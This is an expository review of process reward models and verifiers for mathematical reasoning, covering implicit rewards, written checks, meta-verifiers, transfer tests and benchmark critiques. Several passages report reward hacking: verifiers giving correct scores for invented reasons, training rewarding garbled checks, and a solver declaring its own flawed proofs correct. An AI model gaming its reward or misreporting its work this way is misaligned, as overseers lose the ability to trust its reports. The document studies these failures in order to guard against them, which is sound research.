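Correcting a PRM once is of limited use in reinforcement learning because the solver changes with every update. Developers could collect new Monte Carlo labels as training proceeds, but *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this requires about ten times as many generated solutions as labelling final answers alone.

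Their method, PRIME, avoids step labels altogether. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which derives step scores from a model trained only on final outcomes. The PRM is itself a language model, and the reward for each token is

β log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

where π is the probability that the PRM gives the token, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model and β is a constant. A token that the PRM considers twice as likely as the reference model does gets a reward of β log 2. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises that total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. In each round the solver writes new solutions, a program checks their answers, the PRM trains on the results, and the solver then trains on both kinds of reward.

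A training step took 28% longer with PRIME than with outcome rewards alone (680 seconds compared with 531). But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it took about half the time overall.

Cui and colleagues also tracked how accurately PRMs distinguished right solutions from wrong ones during training. A PRM trained in advance and then frozen started with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while the PRMs they kept updating improved. This shows that updating helps, but the frozen PRM's decline must be approximation error on unfamiliar solutions rather than solver mismatch. The test used finished solutions, which no solver has to continue, and whether a final answer is right doesn't depend on who wrote it. Cui and colleagues also attribute the decline to a shift in the data.

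Other methods limit how quickly the PRM goes out of date. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) retrains the PRM each round on the current solver's attempts and keeps the new solver close to the previous one, because the PRM becomes less accurate as the two diverge. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks whose outcome is either right or wrong. The paper's own method learns step rewards from comparisons between pairs of attempts, using the previous version of the solver as the reference model.

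*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a PRM should be judged by its effect on what the solver learns. Its method, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank steps against each other, which makes precise labels for individual steps less important. It also adds difficult wrong examples without new human annotation.

### Why a forecast can't certify a proof

The main objection to this view is that even a perfect forecast of success doesn't establish that a step is true, since the solver may recover from a false one. Updating the PRM to match the solver makes this problem worse as the solver improves. If a solver can succeed from almost any step, an accurate PRM scores both true and false steps near 1, so its scores are little help in finding errors.

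Monte Carlo labels are also hard to produce for proofs, because they need a known answer to compare with and a proof has none. Someone could define success as completing a valid proof, but counting successes would then require a reliable way to check proofs, which the PRM was supposed to provide.

Setlur and colleagues could reply that they meant their rewards only to help solvers reach more right answers, not to certify anything. That is a reasonable defence of forecasts as a training tool, but it doesn't explain the decline in error detection. First-error F1 measures how well a model judges correctness, not value, and even the PRM trained on human labels scored lower on harder problems.

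PRMs trained only on outcomes do badly on *ProcessBench*. Zhang and colleagues evaluated two EurusPRM models, which use the same kind of implicit reward as PRIME. Both had an average first-error F1 of about 31, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels.

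## The view that checking a step requires reasoning

A PRM that scores a solution in one pass does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the step is to check. To reject the false claim that 481 is prime, it has to find a factor before it outputs a score, without writing down what it has tried. A model that writes out its check can write more when a step is harder. For 481, it can try 7, 11, and 13, and find that 13 × 37 = 481 before giving a verdict.

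People who hold this view think a one-pass PRM judges a step by its appearance when checking it would take more work than one pass allows. Harder problems contain more such steps, so the PRM would catch fewer errors on them even if its training labels were perfect. Stronger solvers would also be harder to check, because their wrong steps look much like their right ones.

### Writing the check before the verdict

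For a generative verifier, the score of step t depends on the problem x, the steps s1…st and the analyses v1…vt that it has written for them:

r = P(Yes | x, s1…st, v1…vt),

the probability that the verifier's next word is "Yes". The analyses vary from run to run, so a user can average the scores of several runs.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a verifier of this kind called ThinkPRM. They started with open reasoning models, which were unreliable checkers without further training. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift first-error F1 by 3 or 4 points. Many checks ended without a usable verdict because the model got stuck in a loop or tried to solve the problem itself.

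To fix this, the team had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that were reasonably short and whose verdict on every step matched the human label. These checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K, and fine-tuning the largest model on them took less than five hours on one GPU. When the team instead required only that the verdict on the last step match the correctness of the final answer, they could keep about twice as many checks, but the resulting PRM was much worse at guiding searches. Generative verifiers therefore still depend on good step labels, though they need far fewer of them.

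GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also runs code. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and reads the output before judging the step. For the claim about 481, the program could list the number's factors.

Its training labels combine two methods. The first divides the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate before the step, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.3 has a ratio of 0.6 and counts as wrong, although an ordinary hard label would usually mark it correct. In the second method, QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs and judged the steps. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution on which the two methods disagreed, about 51% of the total, which left 23,000 training examples, all from MATH problems.

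### Gains over one-pass PRMs

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a one-pass PRM they trained from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in their copy of PRM800K. ThinkPRM's F1 on *ProcessBench* was up to 8 points higher. They also had ThinkPRM recheck its work on 200 solutions to Omni-MATH problems, where the 14-billion-parameter version scored 15 points higher than the one-pass PRM.

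ThinkPRM also beat the one-pass PRM outside mathematics, although both had trained only on mathematics. In best-of-N, its lead was 8% on 86 graduate-level physics questions from GPQA and 4.5% on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. If these are percentage points, the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems, so they are uncertain. On both MATH and the physics questions, ThinkPRM helped mainly with the harder problems, as this view predicts.

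The PRMs in this comparison differ in more than whether they write out their checks. The base models had already learned to reason at length, and training them to score in one pass does not use that skill. ThinkPRM also learned from a larger model's checks, which contain much more information than the labels alone.

In a closer test, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 23,000 examples with the analyses and programs removed, so that it answered "Yes" or "No" immediately. The table gives first-error F1 on *ProcessBench*.

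| Version | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Analysis and code, one check | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Analysis and code, eight checks | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Having GenPRM write out one check before its verdict added 15 points on average, mostly because it found more of the errors. But the gain was about as large on easy problems as on hard ones. From MATH to the harder Omni-MATH, the version with immediate verdicts lost 9.9 points and the version with one written check lost 10.5. If a lack of reasoning caused the decline, the gap between the two versions should have widened on harder problems, but it hardly changed. Averaging eight checks reduced the loss only slightly, to 8.9 points. The decline may depend on how the test is run, though, because Zhang, Jiao and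 colleagues measured almost the same F1 for GenPRM-7B on GSM8K and Omni-MATH.

Most of the benefit came from the analysis, not the code. With eight checks, a version trained and tested on analyses alone averaged 78.8, while one that used only code averaged 69.6.

A one-pass PRM can also make up much of the difference with more training data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on about 344,000 examples, 15 times as many as GenPRM, and averaged 73.5, less than two points below GenPRM-7B with one check. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 78.3, slightly higher than GenPRM-32B with one check, which scored 77.6.

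Written checks also take a lot of compute. Most of ThinkPRM's checks were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so ranking 64 solutions would take between 64,000 and 320,000 tokens, which could instead go toward generating more solutions. Khalifa and colleagues mention two further drawbacks: ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, and once it has judged one step wrong, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow.

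### Longer checks and repeated checks

The best evidence for this view comes from changing only how long a model reasons. Pandit and colleagues ran three models on *Hard2Verify* at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They measured step-level F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps passed and the share of wrong steps flagged. From low to high effort, F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3%, which implies a rise from about 76 to 86. Each model and the solutions it checked stayed the same, so better labels or more familiar data can't explain these gains.

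Pandit and colleagues then tried to get the same improvement from many short checks. They had gpt-oss-20B check each solution 32 times at low effort, drew between 4 and 16 of these checks at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. This barely improved on a single short check. They suggest that checking is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than combining several short judgements.

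Other verifiers have gained more from repeated checks. Eight checks raised GenPRM-7B's average by 5.3 points. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM did about equally well whether it used the same number of tokens for one long check or several separate ones, though separate checks were sometimes slightly better.

Problem difficulty could explain this difference. A majority vote makes the more common verdict even more common, so it helps only if single checks are usually right. Suppose 15 independent checks each have a 60% chance of flagging a wrong step. The majority then flags it 79% of the time, but this falls to 5% if each check has only a 30% chance. On *Hard2Verify*, short checks may miss so many errors that voting loses about as much as it gains.

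The instructions given to a model also affect how well it finds errors. Pandit and colleagues tested two methods: asking for the first error directly, and asking for a verdict on every step, then using those verdicts to identify the first error. Asking for every verdict raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error F1 from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered that of the weaker Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that inspecting every step closely helps only models capable enough to do it well.

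### Whether checking is easier than solving

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not have to be as powerful as the best solvers. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on checking their own solutions. For nearly every problem, the share of steps on which the model's verdict agreed with the human label was higher than the share of steps it had got right.

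That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Suppose a model gets six of a solution's ten steps right. If it then passes every step when checking its work, it agrees with the human labels on six of the ten, the same share it solved correctly. If it flags one of the wrong steps and passes the rest, it agrees on seven. The result shows that the models did better than if they had approved every step, but they could still have missed most of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged fewer than half of the wrong steps across all of *Hard2Verify*.

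A model's ability to solve problems does seem to affect how well it judges solutions, but the effect depends on the problem's difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues compared the two abilities in 15 models. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved roughly linearly with solving ability. On easy problems, better solvers were only slightly better judges, and on hard ones, solving ability made a difference only above a certain threshold.

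Training a model to solve more problems doesn't necessarily make it a better checker. *LeanPRM* trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its F1 on *ProcessBench* fell from 74.3 to 71.2. Checking apparently needs some training of its own, at least in a model of this size.

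### Keeping the verifier level with an improving solver

Since late 2025, several groups have trained generative verifiers for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one and used it to reward a solver that writes proofs. The verifier lists the flaws in a whole proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored the first training proofs. The verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

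A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws a verifier reports exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were used in both the reward and the final measurement, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write checks that the meta-verifier rates highly.

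When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the solver tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the solver's reward to 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the verifier scores a proof 0, the solver now gets 0.24 for accurately describing the flaws and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect.

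To stop the verifier from falling behind as the solver improved, Shao and colleagues trained the two in alternation and used the solver's new proofs to retrain the verifier. They labelled these proofs as follows:

1. The verifier checks each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever a check reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that check several times, and the check counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
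3. If enough valid checks agree on the lowest score that any check gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no check finds a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a label of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found in quality checks that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

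Repeating the check works because a few confirmed objections can outweigh many checks that found nothing. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent checks finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. A majority vote would almost certainly pass the same proof. The procedure also relies on the meta-verifier having an easier job, since it only has to confirm a specific objection.

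But no number of checks will reveal a flaw that the verifier cannot recognise. A proof with such a flaw gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw. Experts who noticed the flaw could correct the label, so removing people from the last two rounds also removed a safeguard.

The final system kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that a verifier can keep up with a solver at this level, although they don't separate the verifier's contribution from the solver's.

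### The limits of written checks

Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest counterexample to the idea that writing out the check is enough. It is a critic, so it writes before it judges, yet its first-error F1 fell from 58.0 on *ProcessBench* to 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. Asking it for a verdict on every step raised the *Hard2Verify* score only to 7.3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also a critic, scored 16.4 on *Hard2Verify*, less than half the 37.3 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a one-pass model of the same size. On these problems, the PRM's specialised mathematical base model and training on step labels helped more than writing before judging.

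Newer models still make mistakes on *Hard2Verify*. *LeanPRM* tested whether Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell if a whole solution was sound. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on sound and flawed solutions, ranged from 81.0% to 86.0%. Judging a whole solution is easier than locating its first error, so these figures are not comparable with first-error F1. Using different instructions, Pandit and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 66.8% for the large Qwen PRM and 57.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.

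Verifiers that reason also remain sensitive to their training data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to write a check of a whole proof and then accept or reject it. On 238 proofs with human labels, the largest improved from 72.5% to 82.4% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8%, and the team retrained it on less varied data:

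- With fewer ways of prompting models to write the training proofs, accuracy fell to 69.9%.
- With fewer sources of problems, it fell to 72.9%.
- With fewer models writing the proofs, it fell to 74.1%.

Each of these datasets was also less than half the size of the original, so the loss of variety may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. But size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the dataset with fewer problem sources was the largest of the three and still reduced accuracy more than the one with fewer models.

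Writing style also affected the verifier's scores. Yang and colleagues rewrote the test set in the style of textbooks, research articles and online forums. The 8-billion-parameter verifier scored 68.5% on the textbook version and 67.5% on the research version, but only 58.2% on the forum version, barely above the 56.7% it had scored before training. A verifier that judged only the mathematics should be much less sensitive to style. These results fit the view that learned scorers fail on unfamiliar material, and suggest that written reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

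Yang and colleagues also encountered the loophole that DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to close. They rewarded only the final verdict, which even a random guess gets right about half the time, so training could reinforce a garbled or repetitive check that reached the right verdict. In the runs that collapsed, severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first such checks. The team added another language model to withhold the reward from visibly defective text, but it doesn't assess the mathematics, so a fluent check with mistaken reasoning can still earn the reward.

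A more accurate verifier may not be a better source of rewards. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this in creative writing, using general reward models that compare two stories instead of scoring steps. Some wrote out their reasoning before answering, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning models agreed more often with a larger reference model about which of two human-written stories was better. The researchers then used both kinds to train story-writing models, rewarding whichever of two new stories the reward model preferred. The answer-only reward models produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference model.

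Raychev and colleagues don't establish what caused the difference. They trained the two kinds of reward model by different methods, so reasoning may not be responsible. The reference model also gives only answers, and it may have favoured writers trained by similar models. A different model judged 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only side in 42, close to an even split. One of their hypotheses is that rewarding only the final preference teaches reasoning that works on familiar stories but becomes unreliable as the writer changes. The experiment didn't test that hypothesis or cover mathematics, where a check can identify a step that is definitely wrong.

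## The view that step-level judgement transfers well enough

Defenders of PRMs can accept the benchmark results and still think PRMs transfer well enough to be useful. Developers mostly use a PRM to choose among candidate solutions, and it can do this better than a majority vote even if it locates many errors at the wrong step. In several experiments, PRMs still improved this choice on harder problems, in new subjects and with new solvers.

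### New exams

In the earliest of these tests, from 2023, Lightman and colleagues used questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students sit for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two high-school mathematics competitions. The exams were newer than the base model's training data, so the model can't have memorised them. The solver wrote 100 solutions per question, and the team compared three ways of choosing an answer. They report 224 questions in total, but their counts for the separate exams add up to 234.

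| Exam | Questions | PRM | Outcome model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues' PRM did best on every exam, although its step labels covered no chemistry or physics. It got 27 more questions right than majority voting, but about 17 of those came from the AMC, whose problems resemble those in MATH. On the three AP exams together, it got 126 of 150 right, against 116 for majority voting. The solver had also written the PRM's training solutions, so only the problems were new. Lightman and colleagues conclude only that their PRM can tolerate a modest distribution shift.

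Lightman and colleagues' science results look better than those of the Qwen PRMs, which transferred poorly to science and logic. The base models may explain some of the difference, since Lightman and colleagues started from GPT-4, while the Qwen PRMs were built on specialised mathematical models.

### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer from easy problems to hard ones. They wanted to know how models could learn to solve problems that are too hard for people to label. They reasoned that checking is easier than solving, so a reward model trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They trained both solvers and reward models on only levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels. They used Llemma, an open mathematical model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

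The reward models improved the choice of answers on the harder levels too. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, beat majority voting by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier ones. With 1,024 samples per problem, the larger solver reached 52.5% on 500 MATH problems from all levels. Majority voting over 256 samples reached 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. The 7-billion-parameter reward model also helped the 34-billion-parameter solver. The best reward models trained on human step labels had also learned from final answers, so the gains can't be attributed to the step labels alone.

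Training solvers on the scores gave weaker evidence. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy after proximal policy optimisation with two sets of training data. The PRM's own training data included no labels for levels 4 and 5.

| Rewards in training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting solver) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
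| Final answers, easy questions only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Final answers on easy questions, PRM on all | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PRM rewards help more on hard problems than final-answer rewards do. However, judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the solver got two more of them right with the PRM on each dataset (39 instead of 37, and 42 instead of 40). Most of the improvement was on easy problems. When the team applied another training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, to questions of all levels with the MetaMath data, the solver's accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%.

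The team found a similar benefit from selection in programming, using outcome models instead of PRMs. The single most likely attempt by a 34-billion-parameter solver was fully correct on 18 of 300 interview-level problems and 1 of 100 competition problems. When an outcome model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 of the solver's programs for each problem, those numbers rose to 32 and 3.

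### From mathematics to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared a PRM trained on mathematics with one trained on code. Both started from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both chose among programs written by three solvers on four programming benchmarks. The mathematical PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. The table averages the results across the four benchmarks.

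| Solver | Single attempt | Majority voting | Mathematical PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

This is good evidence that a mathematical PRM can help select programs. But the change of solver seems to matter more than the change of subject. The mathematical PRM's lead over majority voting shrinks from nearly 5 points with the smallest solver to 2.4 with the larger coding model and 1.1 with QwQ, a reasoning model. The code PRM's lead shrinks in the same way. Stronger solvers may leave less room for improvement, but QwQ still solved fewer than half of the LiveCodeBench problems.

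It's also unclear what transferred. Chen and colleagues fed the selected solutions to a language model and compared which of its parameters they activated. By this measure, the mathematical solutions and programs that the PRMs selected were more alike than the unselected ones. The researchers also describe a case in which passages that rethink earlier work got higher scores. A PRM could therefore carry over a preference for a style of reasoning that often accompanies right answers, without being able to recognise errors in code. Their code experiment measured only selection, so it can't distinguish such a preference from an ability to recognise errors.

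### Solvers outside the training data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested PRMs with solvers that had not written their training solutions. Their method, ER-PRM, uses Monte Carlo labels that lie between soft and hard ones. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability q, the label is

(1/η) ln(1 − q + q·e^η),

where η is a constant. As η approaches 0, the label approaches q, and as η grows, it approaches 1 for any step from which the completer can succeed. For q = 0.25, the label is 0.48 with η = 2 and 0.86 with η = 10.

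The most demanding test used OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of 500 MATH problems in one attempt. The PRM had been trained on solutions and continuations by a weaker DeepSeek model. Using it to choose among 4 candidate solutions raised accuracy to 69.1%. Accuracy was 70.4% with 8 candidates and the same with 64. With a PRM trained on ordinary soft labels, accuracy peaked at 69.3% with 16 candidates and fell to 68.3% with 64.

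A PRM trained on a weaker model's work can therefore help a stronger solver, here by about four points. But Zhang and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, because extra candidates give the PRM more chances to pick a wrong solution that it overrates. They think a PRM may reflect only the weaker model's behaviour and give a low score to any step from which that model usually fails, even if the stronger solver could succeed from it. This solver mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since they also saw reward hacking on MATH when the solver was the DeepSeek model that had produced the training data. They don't report majority voting for OpenMath2, so the gain over a method without a PRM is unknown.

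### Choosing a solution and locating an error

These gains are compatible with the falling first-error F1 because best-of-N depends only on how the PRM ranks the candidates. For example, if a PRM halves every score on hard problems, ranking solutions by their lowest step score still selects the same solution.

Locating an error usually requires an absolute threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for example, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. If every score were halved, every step that used to score below 1 would count as wrong. First-error F1 could then fall to almost zero while best-of-N accuracy stayed the same.

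Even a poor error detector can improve selection. Suppose half of the candidates are sound and the other half contain an error and reach a wrong answer. The PRM finds the error in 30% of the flawed candidates and passes 90% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 45. Picking at random among the candidates that pass gives a sound one 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 56% of the time, compared with 50% without the PRM. This six-point gain is slightly larger than most of the gains above.

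Best-of-N scoring also counts a solution as correct if its answer is right, even when some of its steps are flawed. If a PRM chose solutions with right answers on 60% of Omni-MATH problems, and 51.8% of those solutions had flawed steps, the rate found in *ProcessBench*, only 29% of its choices would be free of errors. That would be too few for someone who wants a proof, though it may be acceptable to someone who wants only the answer.

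The transfer tests also covered smaller changes than the benchmarks do. Levels 4 and 5 of MATH are harder than levels 1 to 3, but they come from the same collection. PRMs score much lower on the Olympiad-level sets than on MATH, and none of these experiments tested selection on Olympiad proofs.

### How the rule for combining scores affects selection

Best-of-N results also depend on how developers combine the step scores. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this by keeping the candidate solutions and their step scores fixed and changing only the rule for combining the scores. Seven models scored sets of 32 solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview generated for GSM8K and MATH problems.

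Zheng removed one step from a solution, had the model rescore the shortened version, and put it back among the candidates, counting a flip if the selected solution changed. Multiplying the step scores led to more flips than taking their geometric mean for all seven models on both problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The geometric mean is the T-th root of the product of T scores, so it doesn't automatically favour solutions with fewer steps.

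The product favours solutions that omit steps, because removing a factor below 1 makes it larger. In Zheng's example, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.45. Without the third step, the product is 0.65, even if that step was necessary. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. The PRM may give the remaining steps lower scores because of the gap, which can cancel the advantage.

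The effect was one to two points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with too few flips to be sure of it. The same PRM's results on unedited candidates matter more for transfer. On 500 MATH problems, choosing solutions by the product gave 372 right answers, and choosing by the geometric mean gave 369. The two rules chose different solutions for 216 problems, but for 149 of these, both solutions had the right answer.

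Two rules can therefore be nearly equally accurate and still choose many different solutions. Likewise, the similar results of the mathematical and code PRMs don't establish that they judge steps similarly. The rules' different choices aren't necessarily worse. When reviewers compared 420 pairs of solutions from unedited candidate sets, most had no preference in 374 of them. Zheng doesn't claim that either rule is better in general. The work also can't explain any of the decline in first-error F1, because that metric uses the step scores without combining them.

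### How much the benchmarks may exaggerate the decline

The case for transfer is stronger if the benchmarks make PRMs look worse at judging steps than they are. Critics can object to the benchmarks' thresholds, labels and standard of correctness.

Using the GSM8K threshold on every set accounts for only about two of the 50 points that the larger Skywork PRM lost, and 3.4 of the 39.8 points that the smaller one lost. The other PRMs gave verdicts directly, so Zheng, Zhang and colleagues didn't have to choose thresholds for them. Even a separate threshold for each set can't correct for scores that shift from problem to problem, so the PRMs may rank solutions to the same problem better than these figures suggest.

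The PRM trained on PRM800K might have gained more from a different threshold, since it passed 86% of sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 30% of first errors. If a stricter threshold had changed these figures to 70% and 40%, its F1 would have risen from 44 to 51, undoing about a quarter of its decline. This example is hypothetical, because the published results include no such test. The objection is weak against *Hard2Verify*, which chose the PRMs' thresholds on solutions from the benchmark itself.

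Zheng, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding roughly 30% of solutions may have removed especially difficult problems. But their removal should make the benchmark easier for PRMs, so it more likely made the decline look smaller than created it.

Wrong labels among the remaining solutions are a more serious concern, since annotators disagreed more often on Olympiad problems. The results of o1-mini give a rough limit on their effect. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the share of first errors it located fell from 88.9% to 74.8%, and the share of sound solutions it passed from 97.9% to 91.7%. If wrong labels caused this whole fall and reduced the PRMs' accuracies in the same proportions, the F1 of the PRM trained on PRM800K would have dropped from 68 to about 60. It actually dropped to 44, so wrong labels would explain a little over a third of its decline. By the same calculation, they would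 explain about a sixth of the larger Skywork PRM's decline. Both shares are probably too high, because part of o1-mini's fall must have come from the Olympiad problems being harder.

*Hard2Verify* sets a stricter standard by requiring the solver to justify every step. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels could pass an unjustified step because those labels didn't train it to reject one. The benchmark also marks steps that depend on an earlier mistake as wrong, but this can't affect first-error F1.

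The difference in standards is smaller than it seems. *ProcessBench* also told its annotators to count missing justifications as errors. PRM800K's annotators were supposed to mark a step as negative unless it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. Pandit and colleagues didn't spell out the full rules for justification in their instructions to critic models, but GPT-5 still flagged 79% of the wrong steps.

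A stricter standard also can't easily explain why PRMs reject sound solutions. If a proof meets the strict standard, a PRM with a looser one should pass it too. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed only 10 of 18 sound solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter version passed 8. Even if the larger PRM had located every first error, its F1 would have been 71, below the 78.3 it scored on *ProcessBench*.

More realistically, we can assume that the PRM would have located 78% of the first errors without the stricter standard, in line with its *ProcessBench* F1. Its *Hard2Verify* F1 would then have been 65 instead of 37, so the standard could explain up to two-thirds of the 41-point gap. This limit is uncertain because there are so few sound solutions. If the PRM had passed three more of them, the same calculation would give an F1 of 75, and the standard could explain almost all of the gap.

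## Whether better labels remove the decline

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues came close to a fair test of whether more accurate labels flatten the decline. They trained two 7-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with the Monte Carlo labels and the other with the judge labels.

### The same solutions with different labels

The team also trained the same base model on two public datasets, *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K. The table gives first-error F1 on *ProcessBench*. The last column gives each PRM's relative drop in F1 from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

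| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 73% |
| Judge, Qwen team's solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 41% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 35% |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 88% |

The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels on the Qwen team's solutions is the only controlled one, because only the labels differ. The human-labelled set also differs in solver, problems and number of solutions (about 264,000), so the smaller decline there may have other causes.

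In the controlled comparison, judge labels cut the decline from 54 points to 25, which is strong evidence that Monte Carlo labels make it worse. But 13 points of that 29-point difference come from the judge-labelled PRM scoring lower on GSM8K. The other 16 are a real improvement on the hardest set. The judge-labelled PRM's score still fell by two-fifths between GSM8K and the hardest set.

The better labels didn't help the PRMs choose solutions. In best-of-8 selection on seven test sets, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on judge labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. Majority voting beat all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues think best-of-N inflates the scores of PRMs that give high scores to flawed solutions with right answers.

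### Opposite failures behind low scores

A low F1 can come from missing errors or from rejecting sound work. The next table separates the two for the same four PRMs.

| Training labels | GSM8K: first errors located | GSM8K: sound solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's solutions | 62% | 91% | 12% | 54% |
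| Judge, Qwen team's solutions | 44% | 99% | 22% | 95% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 46% | 96% | 4% | 95% |

On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels accepts almost every solution, including flawed ones. The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels rejects nearly half of the sound solutions and still correctly locates few errors. Their F1 scores, 7.7 and 19.8 respectively, don't show this difference, and the two models may need different remedies.

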